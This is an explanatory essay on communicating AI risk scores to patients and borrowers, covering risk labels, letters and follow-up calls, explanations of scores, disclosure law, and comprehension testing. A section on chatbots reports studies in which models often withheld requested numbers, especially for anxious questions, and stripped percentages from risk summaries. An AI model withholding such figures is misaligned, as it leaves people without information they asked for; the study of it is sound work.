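The Making Numbers Meaningful review found that labels such as "abnormal" amplify people's reactions. An experiment by Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and colleagues (2007), *Does labeling prenatal screening test results as negative or positive affect a woman's responses?*, is consistent with this. Women imagined receiving a prenatal screening result. Some saw only the chance that the baby had a chromosomal condition, and others saw the same chance with a label. Those who read that the result was "positive" or "abnormal" thought the risk was larger and were more interested in further testing, even though the label added no information to the number.

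A label can affect how the body performs. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2019), Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues tested people's genes and then told them, at random, that they had either a high-risk or a protective version. In the first experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill after being told their supposed genetic capacity for exercise. The message changed how long they could run, how hard the run felt and how well their lungs exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide. In the second, 107 people ate a meal after being told whether their genes made them feel full easily. Those told they had the protective version felt fuller and produced more of a hormone that signals fullness.

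For some measurements, what people were told about their gene had a larger effect than the gene did. The experiments are good evidence that a label can partly cause the outcome it predicts. But they covered only one session after the message, so they don't show that a label makes people less fit in the long run. They also tested labels about a single gene, and a percentage from an AI model might have a weaker effect.

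Labels can also change how people remember or describe their past. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing positive for a genetic predisposition to depression magnifies retrospective memory for depressive symptoms*, gave American adults a sham genetic test and told some of them, at random, that they were genetically prone to depression. Those people then reported more symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks than people who got a different result. The label came after those two weeks, so it must have changed what people remembered or how they described it. Doctors diagnose depression largely by asking about recent symptoms, so a patient who has just read "high genetic risk" might receive a diagnosis partly because of that label.

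One much-disputed risk label is "clinical high risk for psychosis", which psychiatrists use mostly for teenagers and young adults with mild or brief symptoms such as hearing faint voices. About 25 in 100 of them develop psychosis within three years, according to a review by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues (2021). That is far above the rate for other young people, but it means about 75 in 100 carry the label for three years without developing the illness. Critics feared that the label would lead to shame, discrimination and unnecessary drugs. In 2013, the new edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed a similar diagnosis only as a condition that needed more research.

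The evidence on stigma is more mixed than critics of risk labels expected. Yang, Link and colleagues (2015) questioned 38 young people labelled as at high risk of psychosis and found that their symptoms were a greater source of stigma than the label. A name for their experiences also gives some patients a way to get help. This offers little reassurance about AI risk scores. A woman with a 2% risk of breast cancer usually has no symptoms, so the letter reporting her score is the source of any distress she feels after opening it.

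Some researchers avoid calling a risk "high". BCAN-RAY, a British study of breast cancer risk in women in their thirties, calls a ten-year risk from age 40 "average" if it is below 3% and "increased" if it is 3% or more. The official British categories also include "high". *Acceptability of breast cancer risk assessment amongst general population women* explains that women in an earlier study thought "high" would be too alarming in a first notification. Leaving out "high" is kind, and probably wise for a first letter, but a woman at 3% and a woman at 12% would both read "increased", so the woman at 12% needs to be told her number soon afterwards.

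A high-risk label doesn't guarantee that people will seek care, either. *Implementation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction scores in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Gouws, Araya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 publications on heart disease risk scores. In one South African study, only 37% of the people whom health workers identified as high risk visited a clinic. In Ethiopia, 80 of 124 people did so within four weeks. Those who stayed away mentioned cost, lack of time, distrust of the health workers and feeling fine.

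### The case for words and colours

The best argument for labels is that some people can't use the number. Gouws and colleagues found that people in several African countries often could not interpret percentages, probabilities or time periods without a lot of support. In one poor community on the edge of a South African city, people knew the causes of heart disease but thought of risk as something a person either has or doesn't have. Many participants preferred a conversation with a health worker and colours for low, moderate and high risk. For someone who would ignore "12 in 100 over ten years", a yellow band that leads to a blood pressure check is better than an accurate number.

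Richer and better educated people like colours too. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a planned app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. Of these, 53% wanted to see the score as a colour band, 27% as a number and 20% as a descriptive label.

The same residents were confused by the app's sample result, a score of 72 out of 100 with the label "high risk" and a margin of 10 points either way. One asked, "What does 72/100 High Risk really mean?" The result did not show how often houses with that score burn down. One participant suggested combining numbers and colours, which could help only if the number had a meaning. The researchers had not yet built a model, so they had no frequency to report.

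Both sources show what people like, but neither tested whether people understood their risk better with a colour band than with a number. Colours also have the same weakness as words, because the edge of a band falls between two almost identical scores. If an app turned red at 70, the sample house's margin of error would include both yellow and red scores. Red has associations of its own, and many men have trouble telling it from green. For genetic reports, Brockman and colleagues recommend neutral, non-stigmatizing colours that colour-blind people can distinguish. They also recommend giving a percentile without a risk category. The advice on colour is sound, but the percentile would still need an absolute risk beside it.

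### Adding a label to the letter

A writer who has to use a label can make it much less misleading by putting the number first, giving the cut-off and explaining what the clinic does for people on each side. If the label depends on rank, the letter should say so, for example: "We use 'high risk' for the 5 in 100 people with the highest scores. About 8 in 100 people in this group develop the disease by age 70."

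The two women's clinic has to use the NCCN's cut-off, because its doctors follow the guidelines. After the comparison with other women her age, the older woman's letter could add:

> Guidelines call any estimate of 1.7% or more "increased risk", whatever a woman's age. Most women of your age are above that level.

The younger woman's letter needs a different explanation:

> Guidelines define "increased risk" as any estimate of 1.7% or more, whatever a woman's age. Your doctor can estimate your lifetime risk to help you decide together whether to have an MRI scan as well as mammograms.

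The sentence about the older woman's age group is true only if it matches the clinic's own records. If neither woman's care depended on the cut-off, the clinic could leave the label out of both letters.

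## Delivering the score and explaining it

A carefully worded letter can still harm a woman if it arrives on a Friday evening, when she has nobody to phone, or if the doctor she asks about it can't explain the result. Before sending it, a clinic has to decide whether to tell her the score at all, who should tell her and how, and what reasons and advice to give with it.

### Whether to tell

Most people want to know their risk, but a sizeable minority do not. In *Attitudes towards risk-stratified breast cancer screening*, a survey of 5,001 Danish women, 65% wanted to know their personal risk of breast cancer, while 20% did not want it estimated, mostly to avoid worry. In an American survey of 683 women, 87% were interested in their lifetime risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Women want breast cancer risk info from radiologists*. Some of these women might feel differently with a result in front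 of them.

A clinic should ask the patient before it runs the software, because a score is hard to keep from her once it is in her record. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires health organisations to give patients their electronic health information without delay. A patient may therefore see an AI prediction before anyone has discussed it with her, as Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*.

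When the clinic asks, it should also explain what she would give up by declining. If a high estimate could qualify her for an MRI scan, she needs to know that before she says no.

### Who tells

Under the FDA's 2025 order, the Clairity software is a prescription device intended to give "qualified healthcare professionals" a prediction. It must not recommend care or be the sole basis for a decision, and the radiologist should finish reading the mammogram before considering the score. A woman can receive her score, but any advice about what to do has to come from a person.

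The FDA also requires the manufacturer to list the groups in which the model has not been validated and to keep users informed of how well it is performing. Those users are professionals, so patients learn about these limits only if a professional tells them. To reduce the risk that patients will misread a score, the order relies on labelling and on monitoring after the product is on sale. It does not require a comprehension test.

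Patients also say they want to hear from a clinician, preferably one they know. AuntMinnie's *Many women interested in AI-based risk assessment for breast cancer* reports a survey of 319 women at four medical centres, in which 80.5% were comfortable with an AI estimate based on their mammogram. In gynaecology clinics, 82.5% wanted the result from their gynaecologist; in radiology clinics, 57.3% wanted it from a radiologist; and in internal medicine clinics, 63.3% wanted it from their primary care doctor. The women tended to choose the kind of doctor they had come to see, so the survey is better evidence that patients prefer a familiar clinician than that they prefer a particular specialty.

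The clinician also has to understand the score. *Experiences of implementation of personalised risk estimates for breast cancer* (Fennell, Abukar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies, three of which covered women who had received an estimate. One woman's primary care doctor told her that her risk was very high but couldn't explain why. She was upset and began to doubt the result.

Explaining a score takes time that clinics may not have set aside. Benda and colleagues interviewed AI developers, 18 patients and 8 health professionals about software that predicts postpartum depression. Patients wanted a professional to interpret the result, and the professionals wondered when they would find time to do it. A clinic that can't spare ten minutes for each woman with a raised score probably shouldn't start using the software.

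### Letter, portal or conversation

The right way to deliver a score depends on the result. In the studies that Fennell and colleagues reviewed, some women got a letter followed by a phone call and were generally positive about this. Several liked being able to reread the letter, and some were glad to have time to prepare before the call. But one woman at very high risk would have found it "less of a shock" to speak to a doctor first. Another spent two weeks at home "perhaps blowing things out of proportion" and felt fine once she had talked to someone.

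The worst case was a woman at very high risk who got a letter but no call, and believed she "was going to get cancer in the next five years". Almost no screening estimate means that cancer is certain. In the published Clairity results, about 94 of every 100 women in the high-risk group were not diagnosed with cancer within five years.

Women with average results had less need for a conversation, and one thought her hospital visit had been unnecessary. In the survey of 683 women, 57% said they would want a letter if their risk were average, while 34% would want to meet the radiologist. For a raised result, the clinic can send a letter and phone within a day or two, in the order each woman chose beforehand. For an average result, a letter with a phone number is enough.

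People the patient didn't expect can also see the score. One patient Benda and colleagues interviewed feared that a high postpartum depression score could lead child protection officers to take her child. Some patients wanted to share the result with a partner, and one preferred to see it alone. For a sensitive condition, the message should name everyone else who can see the score.

### Two kinds of reasons

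Most people who receive a surprising score will ask why. You can answer by listing the factors that contributed most to the score or by explaining what would have changed the result. These answers can differ. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and accepts anyone with 550 or more. A woman applies and gets 520.

| | Best possible | Average customer | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
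| Payment record | 300 | 290 | 250 |
| Card balance | 250 | 200 | 175 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 115 | 95 |
| Total | 700 | 605 | 520 |

A customer with a low credit score lost 40 points on her payment record, 25 on her card balance and 20 on her credit history compared with the average customer, so the main reason for her low score is a missed payment. Compared with the best possible score, she lost 50, 75 and 55 points on the same three factors, so the main reason is her card balance. A list of factors depends on a comparison, just as a percentile does, and lenders rarely state which comparison they used.

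The lender could instead tell her, "If you paid off your card, your score would be 595 and we would accept you." This is more useful, because she can't undo the missed payment and a longer credit history takes years. But the promise depends on the lender's formula, and is no use if the formula changes before she applies again. Her score could also rise without her finances improving. If she paid off the card with a loan from her brother that the lender couldn't see, she would gain 75 points but be no more likely to repay.

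The most dangerous mistake is to read a contributing factor as a cause. A prediction model learns which facts tend to accompany an event, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. The postpartum depression tool used data fields with names such as "thyroid preparations". A woman who reads that her thyroid medicine raised her score might stop taking it, which could make her ill. But the medicine may raise the score only because women who take it have thyroid disease. A safe explanation would be, "Your score is higher because women who take thyroid medicine have postpartum depression more often. The medicine may not be the reason, so please keep taking it."

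It is less clear how many factors to include. The patients in Benda and colleagues' interviews generally wanted to see all of them, including ones they couldn't change, but in plainer words than the hospital's field names. One health professional wanted the list to include factors that lowered the risk as well. But a woman in the breast cancer review, whose letter mentioned that she had had children late, found this unhelpful because "there's nothing I can do about it". Her reaction deserves more weight because she was reading about herself, while the interviewed patients were discussing an example. A reasonable compromise is for the letter to list the factors the person can act on and offer the full list on request.

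Software that reads only a mammogram doesn't list the reasons for its score. The clinic shouldn't explain the score with the usual risk factors, such as age or a mother's cancer, because they were not the reasons for it.

### A next step

The depression tool recommended a referral to mental health services when a woman's risk was above 30%. When Benda and colleagues showed people a result of 32%, one health professional did not know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or the psychiatrist, and a patient wondered what happened to people in the middle of the scale. If a health professional can't tell what to do with a score, a patient probably can't either.

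The message therefore needs to name an action, a person and a time. The letter to the 42-year-old woman could end like this:

> One of our doctors will phone you on Tuesday to talk about this result and ask about your family history. You do not need to do anything before then.

The 62-year-old has a typical estimate for her age, so her letter needs no appointment:

> Please come for your next mammogram as planned, because a risk of 2 in 100 is low but not zero. If you notice a change in your breast before then, call us straight away.

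This wording is partly a response to the FDA's concern that patients who think a low risk is negligible will miss their normal screening.

### What the law requires

Credit scoring has the most detailed rules about what a message must contain. American lenders that charge some customers more because of their credit reports normally have to notify those customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, part of a rule called Regulation V, lets a lender give every applicant a credit score notice instead. For a loan not secured on a home, the notice must include:

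- the applicant's score, its date and the company that supplied it
- the range of possible scores
- the distribution of other people's scores, as a bar graph with at least six bars or another clear graphic, or a sentence comparing the applicant with other people
- the right to dispute errors in the credit report.

The lender must give this in writing, separately from other information and before the borrower completes the loan. According to the official notice reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 698*, home loan applicants also receive the key factors that affected their score.

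Under these rules, a borrower could learn that her score of 640 is on a scale from 300 to 850 and is higher than 30% of other scores, but the notice doesn't have to include the share of people with that score who fail to repay.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board made clear that disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy a lender's separate duty to give specific reasons for denying credit. For example, a lender may refuse someone with a good score because her income is too low for the loan. The factors that lowered her score by a few points would then be irrelevant to the refusal.

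European law depends more on what the person can understand. In the leading case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her only that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient, and a later court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value.

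The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, its press release). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. The judgment also suggests it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is the second answer our invented lender could give.

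The right covers automated decisions, but it can also apply to a company that only calculates scores and leaves the final decision to its customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in a 2023 case about Schufa, the same court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A doctor who weighs a mammogram score against everything else about a patient probably falls outside the rule.

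Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision seriously affects someone and the organisation relied on a system that the Act lists as high-risk, which includes most credit scoring of individuals. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed systems to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the date in the current text.

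California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses must tell people before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how it affected the outcome.

None of these rules requires a calibrated probability for a stated group and time period, so a company could follow them all without telling a customer how likely the event is.

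### Chatbots as messengers

Whatever a clinic sends, some patients will ask a chatbot what it means. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested four models in March 2025 on ten words that doctors and leaflets use for risk. When the researchers required a number, the models gave these average answers:

| Word | Official European meaning | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
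|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |

A patient who asked about a "rare" side effect could end up thinking it is at least 16 times as likely as the official maximum. The models' estimates were mostly closer to the official meanings than the public's, which average 10% for "rare" and 59% for "common". The official meanings are not always the right standard, since a doctor who calls something "common" in conversation may well mean what the public means, but a patient asking about a leaflet needs them.

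When the question did not insist on a number, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave none about 93% of the time, Grok 2.0 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. Anxious wording more than quadrupled the odds of getting no number.

Newer models do better on a related task. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to read sets of simulated predictions and choose words for how likely the event was and how certain the estimate was. The score measured whether a model used stronger words for higher values, with 1 as perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same words every time it saw the same numbers. It also stayed close to the meanings experts give the words. Most of the other models were small open models, and many did badly.

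On certainty, even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37. That looks worse than it is, because the test required models to use the full range from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain" on estimates that were all fairly precise. For a prediction near 45%, the least certain estimate ranged from roughly 31% to 59% and the most certain from about 42% to 48%. A sensible person might call them all "somewhat certain". When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The lowest probability in the test was 5%, so we can't tell from it how a model would describe the two women's 2%.

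Doctors also use chatbots to draft messages, and the chatbots can leave out important numbers. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT a patient leaflet and a scientific paper on each of six procedures, and asked for an easy explanation of the risks. The chemotherapy paper reported fatigue in 90% of patients and memory problems in 14%, but ChatGPT removed every percentage. When the prompt named both documents and allowed ChatGPT to use details from the paper, its explanations included 94% of the details the researchers were looking for. The first tests used ChatGPT-4 in December 2024, and GPT-5 gave consistent results.

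A doctor who uses a chatbot to draft a letter should tell it to keep the number, the group and the time period, and then check that it did. A patient should paste the whole sentence about 100 women into the chatbot, not just the label. The study behind this advice tested only a few documents.

Chatbots are also getting better at giving advice. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that newer models agree much more closely with American guidelines on preventive care than older models do. The remaining disagreements arise mainly because the newer models avoid definite statements.

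### What telling people changes

Giving patients a personal risk estimate did not increase screening in the largest trial of this for bowel cancer, although people often expect it to. Indiana University School of Medicine's *Informing patients of personal colorectal cancer risks does not increase screening rate* (2025) reports the result. Peter Schwartz, a bioethicist who argues for telling patients how their risk compares with the average, led the trial of 1,084 patients who were due for screening. All received a general guide, and half also learned their personal risk of having cancer or an advanced precancerous growth. The researchers also randomly chose which doctors would see the patient's risk in a reminder.

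In *Personalized risk messages may not increase colorectal cancer screening uptake* (Wong and Su, 2025), 36.8% of the patients who received their personal risk were screened within six months, compared with 41.0% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 10.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, so a large benefit is unlikely. Telling doctors may have helped slightly, with 41.5% screened compared with 36.4%, but this could be chance.

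At one of the two health systems, patients were more likely to take a stool test, which is less invasive than a colonoscopy, if they or their doctor received the patient's personal risk. About 21% took the test, compared with 8% when neither received it. The difference is large, but it appeared in only one system and the researchers made many comparisons, so another trial should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

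The overall result is less of a failure than it looks, because about 63% of the patients were at low risk, and truthfully telling someone this gives her little reason to hurry. Telling people their personal risk may be better for helping them choose a test than for persuading them to have one.

In *Colorectal Cancer Screening Based on Predicted Risk*, Plys, Bulliard and colleagues (2025) mailed 258 people in Switzerland a brochure with their fifteen-year risk and a screening recommendation based on it. They sent 257 others the usual brochure, which presents the stool test and colonoscopy as equal options. About half of each group reported being screened within six months, but 37% of those who got the personal brochure had the test that suited their risk, compared with 23% of the others.

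Nearly all the participants were at low risk, so the brochure mostly steered people towards the stool test. It contained both a number and a recommendation, and we can't tell from the trial which caused the effect. Plys and colleagues suspect the recommendation was important, since giving people their risk followed by several options had less effect in an earlier trial.

*The Colorectal cancer RISk Prediction (CRISP) trial* used a conversation instead of a letter. General practitioners' patients in Melbourne discussed their risk and the screening advice during a visit, while a comparison group discussed lifestyle. After a year, 71.5% had screening that suited their risk, compared with 65.0% in the comparison group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Among patients who were due for screening, the figures were 59.8% and 38.9%. Together, the trials support giving a clear recommendation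 with the number, but there is little reason to expect the number alone to change what people do.

### When people reject the number

Some people understand their risk estimate but don't believe it. *Belief in numbers* (2013) describes an online program that gave 690 women their personal risk of breast cancer. The researchers later asked the women to recall the number, and asked those who got it wrong why. Of these, 22% remembered the number but disagreed with it, according to the Rogel Cancer Center. Laura Scherer, who led the study, later described this group as about 20% of the sample (in Glasgow's *To Trust or Not to Trust Your Breast Cancer Risk Calculation*, 2023), but the 22% covers only the women who gave a different number, so the share of all the women was smaller.

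The most common reason was family history. Some women thought a relative's cancer made their risk higher than the estimate, and others thought having no affected relatives made it very low. A third mentioned a gut feeling. Scherer has suggested three explanations. People may find a high number threatening and look for reasons to dismiss it. The number may conflict with what they already believed. And some people, particularly Black women, may reasonably doubt a tool that researchers built mostly from data on people unlike them.

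People can hold firmly to their earlier view of their risk after they get a score. One British woman placed in the lowest risk group said in an interview that she wasn't convinced, because her family had a history of cancer (*Illness risk representations underlying women's breast cancer risk appraisals*). Woof, McWilliams and colleagues conclude that numbers alone don't change how women see their own risk, and that professionals should first discuss what each woman already believes (*How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense*).

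Repetition may help. In *Perceptions of breast cancer risk after breast density notification*, women who had been told several times that they had dense breasts, which raises the risk of cancer, thought their risk was higher than other women thought theirs was, but women who had just been told for the first time did not. Trust helps too. The women at the British clinic that recalculated their risk mostly accepted the new figure, and *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* links this to their long relationship with the clinic. They found it harder to accept losing their yearly screening.

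Researchers don't yet know whether people who reject an estimate also skip screening. Scherer is running a study that follows about 750 women for a year (FindATrial's *Understanding why women reject personalized breast cancer risk information*). It should finish in April 2028, according to Syfrah's trial listing.

A clinician shouldn't assume that a woman who rejects her score is wrong. If the 62-year-old says that 2 in 100 must be too low because her mother and sister both had breast cancer, she has a good point, because the software used only her mammogram. The clinician should use a model that includes family history and explain any difference between the two results. If her score already accounts for her relatives, the clinician can show her how much they added to it. If she simply has a feeling that she will get cancer, neither calculation is likely to change that, and the clinician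 would do better to ask where the feeling comes from.

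## Testing whether people understood

The two women's letters now contain a number, a group, a period, a comparison and a next step, but nobody knows whether readers will understand them. The experiments behind the wording tested different messages on different people. To find out, the clinic has to show these letters to people similar to its patients and ask them questions with right and wrong answers.

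### Running a comprehension test

1. List the concepts a reader must grasp to use the letter safely. Someone other than the author should check the list, because authors tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them.
2. Write at least one question for each concept, and settle the right answers before anyone reads the letter.
3. Recruit people of the patients' ages, and include many with weak number skills. A few short sums at recruitment will identify them.
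4. Interview eight or ten people one at a time, asking each to explain the letter in their own words, and rewrite whatever they misread.
5. Test the new version on several hundred other people, with the pass mark set in advance.
6. If the letter fails, revise it and test it on new people, because anyone who has seen the questions knows what to look for.

Eight interviews are usually enough to find the common problems. If one reader in four misreads a sentence, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight interviewees will misread it too. If only one reader in twenty misreads it, the chance is 34%, so the clinic still needs the larger test.

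### Questions for the two women's letters

The questions should be about an invented woman who receives the letter. People asked about their own risk may give a different number from the one in the letter because they disagree with the estimate, as some of the women in the breast cancer studies did, and the clinic couldn't tell whether they had disagreed with it or misread it.

| Concept | Question | Right answer |
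|---|---|---|
| Probability | If 1,000 women had this result, about how many would get a diagnosis of breast cancer in the period the letter covers? | About 20 |
| Group | Which women does "2 in 100" describe? | Women aged 40 to 74 with the same mammogram result |
| Period | Does "2 in 100" cover the next year, the next five years or the rest of her life? | The next five years |
| Comparison | Is her estimate lower than, about the same as or higher than the typical one for her age at this clinic? | Higher at 42, about the same at 62 |
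| Comparison | Women of 42 and 62 both have this result. Which is more likely to get a diagnosis within five years? | Neither |
| What the estimate leaves out | Her mother had breast cancer. Does the estimate take that into account? | No |
| What the result does not mean | Does this result mean that she has cancer now? | No |
| Next step | What should she do next? | At 42, wait for Tuesday's call; at 62, have her next mammogram as planned |

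The question about 1,000 women tests understanding, because a reader can copy "2 in 100" from the page without knowing what it means. Some people who understand it will get the multiplication wrong, so the clinic should also ask how many of 100 women will not get a diagnosis. A reader who correctly answers 98 to that question but doesn't answer 20 to the first has trouble with arithmetic, and rewriting the sentence may not help her.

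The wrong answers in a multiple-choice question should come from real misreadings. If the question asks which group the risk score refers to, they could include "women with the same family history" and "all women at this clinic". Questions that are easy to guess overstate how many people understood. If 80% of readers know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, about 90% will get it right. With four options, about 87% would have to know the answer for 90% to get it right. An "I don't know" option reduces guessing.

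### The FDA's 90% rule

The strictest public standard for testing comprehension appears to be an American rule about DNA tests that people buy without a doctor. In 2017 the FDA authorised 23andMe to sell reports on genetic risk for ten conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) sets the requirements, now in 21 CFR 866.5950, for any company selling such reports. In a comprehension test, at least 90% of answers must be correct on each of five concepts: the DNA test's purpose, its limitations, the results, the appropriate action and other factors that may affect the results.

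The rule also requires the company to recruit enough people for sound statistics, with a range of ages and education that represents the likely customers. Participants must have no previous experience of the test or its manufacturer. The company assigns them to groups at random, limits their time, and plans in advance how to account for people who don't respond. A doctor or genetic counsellor has to justify the choice of concepts. The FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) wrote the same requirements into the rule for consumer DNA tests that look for inherited cancer risk. Neither rule covers AI scores from mammograms, for which the FDA requires no comprehension test.

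The 90% pass mark is less demanding than it looks. Before the study, the company must give participants a lesson that defines the report's terms and explains what genetic risk means. A woman opening a letter at home won't have had that lesson. The rule requires participants with a range of education, but not a range of skill with numbers. These reports mostly explain whether a person has a particular genetic variant and don't estimate overall risk, so a pass is weak evidence that readers could understand "2 in 100 over five years". The FDA may also accept a different pass mark for some concepts.

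A high average score can hide poor comprehension of one report, as 23andMe's own study shows. The company questioned 694 people face to face in six places around the country, with quotas for sex, age, race and education, according to Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*, a page that reproduces the FDA's file. Overall comprehension was above 90%, but the score was 73.3% on a report about one variant for G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition that can cause anaemia, according to a separate Innolitics summary. The company responded by changing its page of frequently asked questions, but someone who has misread a report has little reason to open that page.

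The study covered reports on three of the ten conditions. 23andMe (2022) said in a presentation that comprehension had consistently exceeded 90% on each concept. That can be true of the averages even if customers understood some reports less well.

A company needs the FDA's clearance for its first test of this kind. After that, according to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*, it can sell most others without a review if it follows the rule. Customers may therefore receive later reports whose comprehension studies the FDA hasn't checked.

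Ostergren (2015) reports "high overall comprehension" among customers of two genetic testing companies, who averaged 79.1% correct on questions about sample reports. The 1,030 customers read four hypothetical scenarios, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe*. Their average would fall short of the FDA's 90% standard, although the questions were different. These customers had also chosen to buy a genetic test, so the general public might well have done worse.

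### What 270 out of 300 proves

Suppose the clinic tests the younger woman's letter on 300 people, and 270 (90%) answer the question about the period correctly. Another 300 people might do better or worse, and the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93% (by the Wilson method, which works well for percentages near 0 or 100). The clinic therefore can't be confident that at least 90% of its patients would understand. About 281 of the 300 would have to answer correctly for the lower end of the interval to pass 90%.

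The FDA rule requires only an observed rate of 90%. A letter that 88% of patients would understand has about a one in six chance of reaching 270. If the clinic tested three such drafts, each on new people, at least one would pass about four times in ten. A letter that 88% would understand would almost never reach 281, but one that 95% would understand would reach it nearly nine times in ten. A clinic that expects to revise its letter several times should use 281 for the final round.

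The clinic should also report how many people got everything right, because that share can be well below 90% even when each concept passes. With five concepts at 90% each, 59% of readers would get all five right if the mistakes were unrelated, and only half would if every mistake came from a different person.

An overall pass can also hide a group that failed. If 222 of 240 confident readers and 48 of 60 people with weak number skills answer correctly, the overall score is 270 of 300, or 90%. But one in five of the people with weak number skills, who most needed the letter to be clear, misread it.

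The pass mark should be higher for questions where a mistake does more harm. If the clinic sends 10,000 letters a year and 90% of readers know that the result doesn't mean cancer, 1,000 women a year may think they have it. I would want at least 97% of readers to get that question right. I would accept less than 90% on the question about how a woman's risk compares with that of other women her age, since a woman who gets it wrong can still act sensibly.

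### Two small tests from 2026

The University of Waterloo study by Ngai and colleagues, whose participants disagreed about what a diabetes percentage meant, also compared how well people felt they understood with how well they actually understood. The display showed a patient's estimated risk beside the population average, along with charts of other people's risks and of the factors behind the estimate, and figures on the model's accuracy. Users could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status.

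The 15 participants spent five to eight minutes on the results and another five to eight on the controls. After each part, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered questions such as what the estimate meant, whether a risk above 50% would be common, and what would happen to the estimate if the patient lost weight. The researchers then marked the answers.

Ngai and colleagues compared nine people's confidence ratings with researchers' marks for their understanding. Six understood the results better than they had thought, and eight understood the controls better. One person did much worse than they had thought on both. But the ratings and marks are not on the same scale, so the gaps may mean little. The participants' technical training may also have made them unusually aware of what they didn't know.

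The questions missed some of the worst confusion. None directly tested whether participants knew what period the risk covered, although some couldn't tell. One participant didn't know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. Several struggled with the chart of factors, and one thought it wouldn't help the average person.

Using the controls to lower the patient's weight sometimes raised the estimated risk, and changing the smoking status sometimes made no difference. Ngai and colleagues point out that the software changed the weight but kept cholesterol fixed, which could produce a combination unlike the patients in the training data. A participant who noticed the estimate rise as weight fell had read the display correctly, but could have wrongly concluded that losing weight increases the risk of diabetes. Before testing whether people understand a message, the clinic has to check that what they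 would learn from it is true.

*Development and pilot testing of a prostate cancer polygenic risk report* (Griffin, Danowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that was tested before a genetic screening trial that plans to enrol 5,000 men. The report uses icon arrays to compare a man's lifetime risk with the general population's. A separate question-and-answer page has a bell curve and a graph of how risk builds up with age. In late 2024, the researchers interviewed eight men while showing them the documents on a shared screen.

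Most of the men found the arrays helpful, but many misread or ignored the curves. One, who considered himself fairly smart, didn't know what "cumulative incidence" meant. One man called a 37% lifetime risk "scary high", while another thought it did not seem high. Both may have understood the number, but a comprehension test can't determine how worried someone should be. Several wanted to know what to do next. "What is the plan? What do I do?" asked one. Participants in the diabetes study had the same complaint, which is a good reason to test whether people understand both the number and the next step.

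Eight interviews were too few for Griffin and colleagues to demonstrate that the report was comprehensible, as they conclude they did, and the men had already taken part in interviews about prostate screening. One man described 37% as the chance of getting prostate cancer "at age 80". He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have thought the risk applied only to that age. A question with a right answer would have settled it. The pilot did serve its purpose of finding problems while the researchers could still fix them.

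### How a test can mislead

Asking people whether they feel informed is a poor test of whether they understood. The BBC readers who were content with "50% lower" overrated their understanding, while most of the nine people in the diabetes study may have underrated theirs. Since the error can go either way, the clinic can't correct for it.

Another mistake is to test memory while people can still see the letter. A reader can then answer "five years" by looking it up. Her ability to find the answer is worth testing, because she will have the letter at home, but it doesn't show what she will remember when her doctor asks about it a month later. The men in the prostate pilot had even more help, since the interviewers guided them through each section first. The clinic can ask the questions once with the letter and again by phone a week later without it, then report the two results separately.

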